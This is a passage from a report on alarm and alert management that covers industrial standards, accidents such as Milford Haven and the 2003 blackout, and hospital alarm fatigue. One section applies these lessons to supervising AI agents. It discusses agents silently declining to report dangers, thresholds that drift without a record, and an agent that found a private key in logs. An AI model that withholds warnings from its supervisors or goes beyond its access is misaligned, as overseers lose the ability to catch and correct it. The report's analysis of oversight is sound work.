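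Many notifications don't count as alarms because they don't require a response. The *Alarm Philosophy Document Template* (2011), which the safety consultancy exida wrote for plants to adapt, sorts notifications by whether the event is abnormal and whether the operator has to act.

| | Operator must act | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | Alarm | Alert |
| Expected event | Prompt | Message |

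"Alert" here has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this report and covers only abnormal events that the operator should know about but need not act on. A pump that stops on schedule produces a message, while one that stops unexpectedly produces an alarm if the operator can do something about it, such as starting a backup. In exida's template, acknowledging an alarm or writing down a reading does not count as a response, because neither corrects the problem.

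### The life of an alarm

Both standards organise alarm management as a ten-stage life cycle. A new plant starts by writing an alarm philosophy, which sets definitions, responsibilities, priorities and performance targets. An existing plant may start by measuring or auditing its current alarm system. The life cycle covers alarms from the ordinary control system and the safety system, two systems that IEC 61511 requires plants to keep adequately separate.

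Staff next identify possible alarms from hazard studies, engineering drawings and reports of past incidents. A team from several disciplines then decides whether each one is needed, a step called rationalization. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper from another supplier, the team asks whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act to prevent a defined consequence, and whether another alarm already reports the same thing. If the alarm passes, the team records its cause, consequence, correct response and the time available to respond in a master alarm database. Its priority depends on how severe the consequence is and how quickly the operator must act.

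This work is slow, but the alternative is to accept the control system's default alarms. A single measuring instrument can come with six or more possible alarms, and Siemens describes projects that switch them all on at default limits of 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of the instrument's range. Years later, staff are afraid to delete any of them because they assume somebody had a reason for adding them. The database removes that uncertainty by recording why each alarm exists.

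Suppose a valve sticks and the level in a tank rises by one percentage point a minute. The operator needs 12 minutes to find the cause and send a colleague to close another valve. An alarm at 95% would be accurate but too late, because the tank would overflow in 5 minutes. An alarm at 85% would leave 15 minutes, which is enough. A team therefore has no basis for choosing a threshold until it has worked out what happens if nobody acts and how long the response takes.

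During detailed design, engineers also stop the alarm from sounding repeatedly. A deadband keeps it active until the level has fallen clearly below the threshold, and a delay prevents brief excursions from triggering it. For a level measurement, the recommended starting points are a deadband of 5% of the range and a 60-second delay. The tank's alarm would then sound once the level had stayed above 85% for a minute, and it would clear only below 80%. The delay uses one of the 15 minutes. Siemens cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, in which delays and other configuration changes reduced operators' alarm load by 45–90%.

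One event can still set off many alarms. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a compressor that supplies air to valves around a plant. When its motor fails, the compressor's own alarm identifies the problem for the operator, and a dozen others then go off because the valves have lost their air. (A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect on Waymo, whose robotaxis sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them.) ISA (2019) warns that alarm floods may persist for this reason even after a plant has followed all the basic practices. Advanced designs therefore adjust which alarms are active to suit the state of the plant, for instance by hiding a low-flow alarm when the pump has already tripped.

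In the remaining stages, staff test the alarms and train operators before the system goes live, and operators then work from written procedures that give the likely cause and the correct action. Maintenance staff test and repair the instruments. Others monitor the system's performance, review proposed changes and audit the whole process from time to time. Siemens recommends that the control system log every change with its time, the old and new values and the person responsible, and that staff periodically compare the running settings with the master database. That comparison would reveal a limit that had been changed from 10.0 to 99.99 without approval, which operators might not notice from the alarm list because an alarm with that limit might never sound.

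### Performance targets and their basis

The numerical targets apply to each operator's console and should be checked against at least 30 days of data. The following figures come from Siemens' summary of the 2009 American standard and from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a British-based engineering body.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
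| Average rate | About 1 alarm in ten minutes, and 2 at most |
| Peak rate | No more than 10 in any ten minutes |
| Time spent in alarm floods | Less than 1% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Less than 1%, and 5% at most |
| Chattering alarms (which switch on and off repeatedly) and fleeting ones (which clear almost at once) | None |
| Stale alarms (active for more than 24 hours) | Fewer than 5 a day |
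| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. EEMUA's third edition allowed more stale alarms, up to nine.

Averages can hide the periods that matter most. A console could spend seven hours of a 30-day month in flood and still meet the 1% target, which allows 7.2 hours. It would fail the limit on the peak rate, so a plant needs both limits. The IChemE Safety Centre makes a related point about averages taken in normal running, noting that operators hardly need alarms when the plant is stable and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

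The target for the average rate rests partly on measurement. Metzger traces it to a survey of plants that Bransby and Jenkinson published in 1998, which EEMUA used for its first edition the following year. The figures looked demanding, so the ASM Consortium ran human-factors research and concluded in 2004 that they matched what an operator could handle. A comparison of its members' sites a year later found that plants could meet the targets but most did not, and some missed them by a factor of ten or more. The Consortium was an interested party because it had supported EEMUA's guide from the start, although looser targets would have cost its members less to meet.

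The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the figure on the grounds that an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond. The figure applies to a large plant with a central control room, and under the guidance, smaller plants and other industries should adjust the numbers. Slaugenhaupt calls the threshold for "too many" alarms partly subjective, because it depends on how urgent and complicated the responses are and how experienced the operator is. An operator who can clear each alarm in 30 seconds can handle more of them than one who has to send somebody across the site each time.

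The other targets are based more on agreement among experts. ISA's committee had about 90 members, 25 of them voting, and worked through more than 8,000 comments before it approved the 2009 standard. IEC says its documents express an international consensus of opinion. Such a process can gather a great deal of experience, but it does not show that operators perform better when 5% of alarms are high priority than when 8% are. The reasoning behind the priority target is simply that a high priority loses its meaning if most alarms have it.

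There is little evidence that meeting the targets prevents accidents. ABB reports that alarms at a gas-processing plant in Egypt fell from 400 in ten minutes to 8 after a redesign, while shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB led the work and had no comparison plant, and other improvements may have contributed. If the alarm figures are averages, the plant's alarm rate was still four times the maximum manageable rate given in the standards.

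### Three permitted ways to silence an alarm

There are good reasons to silence some alarms. A faulty sensor may set off an alarm every few seconds, and a unit shut down for repair will keep its low-flow alarm active all day. ISA-18.2 recognises three forms of suppression, each with different controls.

| | Shelving | Suppression by design | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reason | A nuisance alarm is distracting the operator | The alarm is irrelevant in the plant's present state | Equipment needs maintenance or testing |
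| Who silences it | The operator | Logic that engineers have written in advance | Usually maintenance staff, by hand |
| Who authorises it | The site, through the rights it gives operators | Whoever approves the design and any later change to it | Whoever the site's out-of-service procedure names |
| How long it lasts | Until a preset time runs out | While the specified conditions hold | Until staff have repaired and tested the equipment |
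| Record | The reason, and a display of all shelved alarms | The documented logic, and a display of the suppressed alarms | The reason, any interim alarms, the tests required, and a list of all alarms out of service |

Shelving differs from turning an alarm off because it has a time limit, so a shelved alarm comes back even if the operator forgets about it. Each site sets the limit in its alarm philosophy, so one plant might allow an hour and another a full shift. IEC adds separate provisions for shelving "highly managed alarms", a class that a site reserves for its most critical alarms, and for removing them from service.

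Suppression by design is both convenient and risky because nobody has to make a decision at the time. Slaugenhaupt divides it into static and dynamic forms. Static suppression hides alarms when the plant is in a known state, such as start-up. During an upset, dynamic suppression determines which alarms matter and hides the rest. Dynamic suppression can be harder to design than a safety function, because a single set of rules may affect hundreds of alarms, and the rules work only if the plant's sensors can detect the conditions they refer to. A mistake in the rules could hide an alarm that the operator needs.

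No timer restores an alarm that is out of service, so the plant relies on procedure. Staff document why they removed the alarm and what will warn the operator in the meantime, and Siemens recommends that they review the full list of out-of-service alarms before restarting the equipment. ABB's comparison of the standards also lists targets of zero unauthorised suppressions and zero unauthorised changes to alarm settings, and a limit of 30 shelved alarms. The principle behind all these rules is that people may silence an alarm but must not be able to hide that they have done so.

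### Four accidents

#### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, shortly before 09:00, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent more than four hours trying to stabilise the plant. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up and overfilled a drum in the flare system. At 13:23, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. The blast and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

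HSE's investigators found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the operators had divided them equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes, over 12 times the level at which an alarm flood begins. The operators had given up on the alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help", a phrase Siemens quotes from the HSE report. ABB uses the accident to illustrate why plants must keep the number of high-priority alarms small.

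With that many alarms, nobody could have worked through them one by one. A quieter system might still not have saved the refinery, because the operators also had a false valve reading and displays that gave them no overview of the process. Those 11 minutes would have made up 0.025% of a 30-day month, too little to exceed the target for time in flood.

#### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 14:14. The US-Canada task force that investigated found that the program had stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up, and the program issued no further alarms. The operators' screens did not show that the alarms had stopped. At 14:32, a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it.

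Both servers hosting the software had failed by 14:54. The failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted a server at 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Three major lines failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41 after touching trees. The operators recognised the problem at about 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. Shortly after 16:05, another line failed and the collapse spread beyond control, cutting power to around 50 million people.

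The operators took silence to mean that all was well, much as the supervisor in the persuasion model does when an agent does not report a danger, although here no one was hiding anything. The task force also blamed FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees, its poor understanding of its own network and inadequate support from the regional organisation meant to watch over the grid. Working alarms would have given the operators more than an hour to act, but they might not have cut off enough customers in time to save the rest, so the case is stronger evidence about detecting a failure than about preventing the blackout. A system that sends nothing when all is well looks the same when it has broken, and telephone calls from outsiders did not quickly convince the operators that something was wrong.

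#### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Drilling mud began to spill onto the rig floor at about 21:40, gas followed, and the first explosion came at 21:49. Eleven of the 126 people on board died.

The chief electronics technician of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig testified to the official inquiry that the general alarm had been "inhibited" for about a year. Sensors could still detect gas or fire and show it on a control panel, but the alarm would not sound throughout the rig unless a person activated it. The technician said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the arrangement was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice. The US Coast Guard's report listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems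 among the failings that worsened the disaster.

The two accounts agree about the setting but not about whether it was reasonable. Putting a person between the sensor and the alarm prevents needless evacuations, but it relies on that person to act within minutes during an emergency. Most of those who died were working on or near the drill floor, where the crew already knew about the blowout, so an automatic alarm might not have saved them, though it could have given people elsewhere on the rig more warning.

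#### Pryor Trust, 2018

On 22 January 2018, gas burst out of the Pryor Trust well in Oklahoma and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the drillers on both the day and night shifts had switched off the entire alarm system. As a result, they missed signs that gas was entering the well.

The Board's investigators also found that the alarm system did not adjust to different stages of the work, such as drilling and pulling out pipe, and would have produced excessive unimportant alarms during the 14 hours before the blowout if it had been on. They considered this a likely reason the drillers had turned it off. exida reports that the contributing factors named by the Board included the lack of an alarm philosophy, of rationalization, and of alarms that adjusted to the state of the rig.

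None of the three permitted forms of suppression allows what happened here. Shelving would have silenced individual alarms only temporarily, and an out-of-service procedure would have required a reason and an interim warning. The case also shows that Turan's model of a tiring reviewer is optimistic in assuming that the reviewer catches at least 20% of dangers however many alerts arrive. The drillers responded to none of the alarms, genuine or not.

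### What an accident report can prove

An official investigation can establish what happened and when, often from logs that nobody had a chance to alter. One such case is enough to prove that a type of failure is possible. The 2003 Northeast blackout showed that experienced operators do not always notice within minutes that their alarms have stopped.

Accident reports are weak evidence of how often a failure leads to harm, because investigators rarely study the days on which nothing went wrong. If alarm floods preceded nine in ten major accidents but also accompanied nine in ten upsets that operators brought under control, a flood would not help predict which upsets end in disaster. The ASM Consortium's survey suggests that this is a real difficulty, since many plants far exceeded the recommended alarm rates and very few of them can have been close to a major accident.

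Claims about what would have prevented an accident are also uncertain. Siemens writes that the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England could have been prevented if the tank's gauge or high-level switch had notified the operator. This is plausible, because the tank overflowed without a warning from either device, but it assumes that the operator would have noticed the alarm, believed it and stopped the flow in time. The operators at Milford Haven received many alarms and were unable to use them. Motives are even harder to establish. The Chemical Safety Board could calculate which alarms the Pryor Trust system would have sounded, but the drillers' reason for switching it off remains an inference.

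### Applying the rules to an AI agent

The standards divide the work on each alarm among different people. If an agent sets its own alert thresholds, it takes over several of these duties, and no one is responsible for some of the others.

| Duty | Holder in a plant | Holder if an agent sets its own thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what deserves an alarm | A team from several disciplines | The agent |
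| Setting the threshold and priority | Engineers, from the recorded consequence and response time | The agent |
| Silencing an alarm for a time | The operator who would otherwise hear it | The agent |
| Approving a change to a threshold | A reviewer, under the change procedure | Nobody |
| Testing that the alarm works | Maintenance staff | Nobody, unless people stage test incidents |
| Auditing the system | Auditors with access to the alarm records | The supervisor, possibly from records that the agent wrote |

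The most important difference between industrial alarms and an agent's alerts is who silences them. An operator who shelves an alarm is the one who would have received it, so they know it is silent. When an agent decides that something is not worth reporting, the supervisor does not know a decision was made. The standards require a display of shelved alarms, and an agent could be made to keep a similar list of issues it considered raising but did not. But the list would contain only the possible problems that the agent recognised and was willing to record.

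Change control is also difficult because a threshold that a model has learned is not stored as a number anywhere. If the threshold is a number in a settings file, such as the $100 limit on expense claims, staff can lock the file and compare it with an approved copy, as a plant does with its master database. A learned threshold may shift with the wording of the task or after an update to the model, and no log would show the old and new values. To detect a change, the supervisor would have to give the agent the same test cases at intervals and see whether it still escalated the same ones.

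The performance targets would offer little protection against an agent that fails to alert its supervisors, because nearly all of them guard against over-alerting. An agent that never contacted anyone would meet the targets for average alert rate, floods, chattering alerts and stale alerts, as would FirstEnergy's software during its 88 minutes of silence. An organisation that copied only these targets would therefore reward its agents for sending fewer alerts. Plants guard against missing alarms mainly through rationalization and testing, which establish what should trigger an alarm before anyone measures performance.

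The figures may not transfer to AI agents either. At one every ten minutes, 100 approval prompts would take over 16 hours, and users of coding agents may face hundreds in a session. But many of those prompts take seconds to answer, and an agent, unlike a filling tank, can often wait for a reply. The plant figure is therefore more useful as a warning about the scale of the problem than as a limit, and a suitable rate for agents would have to come from measuring how well people judge the prompts.

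The analogy fails most clearly at rationalization. A plant has a fixed set of instruments, so a team can work through the list of possible alarms even if there are a few thousand. An agent's possible alerts can't be listed this way. An engineer might have thought of an alarm for a locked folder before Chen and colleagues ran their experiment, but few people would have listed in advance what happened in the Hugging Face incident, where the agent found a private key in some logs.

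A team can still make part of the list, because an agent has a finite set of tools. It can rationalize alerts for deleting a file, sending a payment or changing a permission, and give each one a threshold, a response and an owner. The list becomes less useful as tools become more general. A tool that runs any command is one entry, but the same command may be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Testing is limited in the same way. A technician can check the tank's alarm by feeding it a false reading of 90%, because the team has already specified what should happen at that level. Testers can stage some dangerous situations for an agent and see whether it calls for help, but they have to infer from those how it will behave in situations nobody listed.

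## Hospital records of ignored and overridden alerts

Unlike accident reports, hospital records also cover uneventful days, because hospital computers log thousands of warnings, and often how staff responded. Some warnings come from bedside monitors, which track a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood oxygen and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Someone, usually a nurse, then has to go and check on the patient. Others are prescribing alerts, which appear on a doctor's screen while the doctor is ordering a drug, for instance because the patient has a recorded allergy to it. The doctor has to accept or override the alert before continuing. Researchers therefore measure how many minutes staff take to respond to monitor alarms, and what share of prescribing alerts doctors override. An AI agent's notice to a supervisor who is busy elsewhere resembles a monitor alarm, and its approval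 prompt resembles a prescribing alert.

### Alarms at the bedside

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. There were about 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or one about every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes, which exceeds the maximum average alarm rate for a plant operator.

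Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances, using seven heart tracings and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms examined, because the monitor failed to count heartbeats that were faint in most of the tracings, although one tracing showed them clearly. Even if every alarm from that patient was false, about 80% of the others were too.

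A true alarm may still need no response. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

People had chosen some of the settings that caused the excess alarms. The hospital had changed the alert for one minor rhythm disturbance from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of these warnings were false, and even the true ones called for no treatment. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alarms for a persistent irregular rhythm, averaged 211 an hour over a six-day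 stay. Drew and colleagues note that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% of those on an ordinary ward, required any action. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers compared the nurse's response time with the number of alarms requiring no action from the same patient in the previous two hours.

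| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 needless alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest quarter became far slower. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses or how ill the patients were.

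Fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would reasonable inference by the nurses. A nurse who has just found that a child keeps kicking off a sensor has reason to think the next alarm has the same cause. Nurses outside the room also had little other information, because the monitor's messages to their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The text was the same for a cardiac emergency as for a loose wire.

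A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses can be slow to respond on average but still reach critical alarms quickly. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, gives a mean response time of over ten minutes, with fewer than 1% of alarms needing action. Nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The circumstances in which they were fastest included being early in a shift, having only one patient and having already answered an alarm that needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. The slower responses late in a shift fit Turan's model of a reviewer who tires, but that model does not include the effect of an earlier genuine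 alarm, because it assumes that every alert makes the reviewer worse.

### What an override rate measures

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49–96%, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 46.2–96.2% across 23 studies. An override may be the right decision, for instance if the patient has taken the drug safely for years or the doctor already plans to monitor the risk, so these figures alone don't prove alert fatigue, though many commentators treat them as proof.

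One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged the overrides against published evidence and guidelines.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
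| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

The last column combines the other two and assumes that the overrides the panel judged were typical. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

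These judgements vary widely between studies. For drug interaction alerts in intensive care, one study in the review found none of the overrides appropriate and another found 84% appropriate. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from differences in the alerts or the criteria.

There is less evidence about harm. Only five of the 23 studies examined injuries from drugs, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding an increase after inappropriate overrides. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found only one that reported outcomes for allergy alerts specifically. In that study, overrides rarely led to an injury, as one would expect if most of them were right.

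A better sign of fatigue is that prescribers respond in the same way regardless of an alert's content. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before, often after staff had recorded the allergy. This earlier use seems to justify most of the overrides, but prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for drugs with no record of earlier use. They overrode 98.5% of alerts when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was milder.

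The most common reason prescribers entered for overriding an alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Habit may not explain all the overrides, though. About 90% of the alerts concerned a drug related to the recorded allergen rather than the allergen itself, so many of the alerts for patients with no history of safe use may also have been needless. The study did not measure whether any patient came to harm.

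The same comparison would be possible for an AI agent's approval prompts. A supervisor who approves 99% of requests may be reading carefully if nearly all of them are harmless. If the supervisor also approves 99% of the requests that an independent reviewer would have refused, the prompts provide almost no protection.

### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues point out that "alert fatigue" can refer to two processes. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information and have too little time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which they respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts or lighter workloads, while desensitization calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

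The researchers tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a smaller share of alerts when they had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. The 1.6 million alerts were too many to judge by hand, so the researchers used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts, counting those that the same clinician received again for the same patient within a year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

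Clinicians accepted around a fifth of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18–40%) and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. At that rate, a clinician with 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 17%, other things being equal. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall. The link between repeats and acceptance was similar in size for drug alerts, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

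The result for reminders is consistent with overload, but much of it could have a simpler explanation, which is that clinicians may have time to act on only so many reminders per visit. If reminders rose from the median of 3.2 per visit to 4.2 and the number accepted stayed the same, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, which is within the confidence interval. Clinicians limited by time in this way might still be choosing well among the reminders. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is harder to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs, may explain this.

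To test for desensitization, they followed new reminders from the month each was introduced. Desensitization would make acceptance peak early and then decline. Only six reminders had been used long and widely enough to study, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed that pattern. Its acceptance may have declined instead because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This is weak evidence against desensitization. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitized to reminders in general, in which case their response rate to a new one would start low and stay low. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both processes may occur, and desensitization may be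 more likely when an alert offers the clinician little.

Repeated alerts remain the most promising target under either explanation. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. If they had accepted the first alert, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats. The first decision largely determined the later ones, so repeating the alert usually interrupted clinicians without producing a new decision. The same may be true when an agent repeats a request that its supervisor has already approved or refused, provided the circumstances haven't changed.

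### When hospitals cut the number of alerts

If needless alerts cause people to miss important ones, removing them should improve the response to those that remain. The best test is a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024). The units switched, one after another in random order, to a system that alerted staff only to drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers separate the system's effect from other changes over time. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, an American organisation of nursing leaders, reports that patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. This is fairly strong evidence that a shorter list of alerts can change what doctors do. The result concerns the drugs patients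 received, and high-risk combinations do not always cause injury.

Before-and-after studies are harder to interpret, partly because removing alerts can change the override rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If pharmacists had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then accept 7 of every 50, and the override rate would fall to 86% without anyone paying more attention. Comparing the override rates before and after the change for only the alerts the hospital kept would be more informative.

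Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies of bedside monitors in intensive care. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% cut needless alarms by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff fitted the limits to individual patients. The review cites a meta-analysis that found alarm management programmes had only a small overall effect on alarm frequency. Few of the nine studies measured patient outcomes, so they cannot establish that quieter units were safer. Quieter settings may not relieve staff either. A pilot by Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default limits and a standard training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in an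 intensive care unit.

A hospital that reduces alarms can guard against cutting too many by also tracking the danger they warn of. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) aimed to halve one type of oxygen alarm for newborn babies, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, and also monitored how long the babies' oxygen stayed within the target range. Wider alarm limits might have reduced the alarms while leaving babies outside that range for longer, and the alarm count alone would have made this look like a success.

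### Silenced and unheard alarms

Staff may also turn alarms off to stop the noise. Drew and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a medical instrument association have warned of deaths after clinicians silenced monitor alarms. They also describe a patient who died at a prestigious hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, although it is hard to tell afterwards whether staff forgot the alarms or never noticed them.

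*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites 98 serious alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal, recorded between 2009 and 2012 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The FDA counted 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2010. The review does not give the number of these cases that involved silencing, and other failures are common. In one analysis of heart monitor incidents, human errors such as flat batteries, badly connected wires and poor communication accounted for about 47%. Like accident reports, these totals cannot show what share of silenced alarms ends in harm.

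Shah and Senapati describe silencing as a way for staff to protect themselves from constant noise. If so, forbidding it without reducing the noise is unlikely to work for long. They also warn that many hospitals send alarms to a single central station. If the person there is absent or overwhelmed, an urgent alarm may reach nobody else. They propose sending urgent alarms straight to the phones of assigned staff, then to others after a set time.

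### AI that filters clinical alerts

Hospitals have begun to use AI to remove false alerts before anyone sees them. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) examines one such filter, made by the device company Medtronic, at four Scottish hospitals. The patients have loop recorders, small implants that monitor the heart's rhythm and send suspicious episodes to a clinic. The filter withholds episodes it classifies as false, but fixed rules let some through, including irregular rhythms lasting more than an hour and episodes linked to symptoms.

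Among 445 patients, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 in the period before the filter was switched on to 2,509 in the period after. The filter caused only part of this drop by withholding 1,007 alerts, or 29% of the 3,516 that staff would otherwise have received. The rest of the drop came from 745 fewer alerts arising in the first place. Alexander and colleagues describe both periods as 12 months long, but they date the switch-on to 25 May 2025, and the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. A shorter second period would explain some of the drop. Gaps in monitoring may also have contributed, since 104 patients were disconnected at times. The 29% figure is more reliable than the 41% because it compares alerts within the same period.

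By withholding 1,007 alerts, the filter saved staff an estimated 185 to 218 hours, at 11 to 13 minutes per review. But the study did not examine what happened to patients, and only the filter had classified the withheld alerts as false. A specialist would need about 20 hours to check a random sample of 100. Even if all 100 were false, the share of real episodes among the withheld alerts could still be as high as 3%, or about 30 of the 1,007.

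*Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) simulated an alarm filter on intensive care records. Its best model produced 38% fewer false alarms than fixed limits, but it missed about 15 in every 100 real events (a detection rate of 84.6%). The simulation did not model how staff would respond, and nobody has yet tested the filter on patients as they receive care.

The gains reported for commercial systems are larger. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that the MedAware system at an Israeli hospital generated almost 100 times fewer prescribing alerts than the hospital's older rules and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If the second figure is a rate per alert, the total number of changes would have fallen by about 92%. That could be a good result if most of the earlier changes were trivial, but the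 summary does not give enough information to tell. In Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, so the software was also finding problems that the rules had missed.

People can also filter alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a study in which pharmacists screened alerts before doctors saw them, raising the share that were valid from 20.1% to 71%. This protects doctors' attention but takes up pharmacists'. A pharmacist still sees the alerts that don't reach doctors, whereas nobody saw those that the Scottish filter withheld.

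### Alerts designed for a paying customer

Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to American doctors, designed some of its alerts to help drug companies, unlike the systems described so far, which were meant to help patients. According to the US Justice Department's announcement of January 2020, drug makers paid the company to let them help design alerts. They could choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and in some cases write its wording. Practice Fusion sought nearly $1 million from one opioid manufacturer for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the manufacturer's drugs. The company admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

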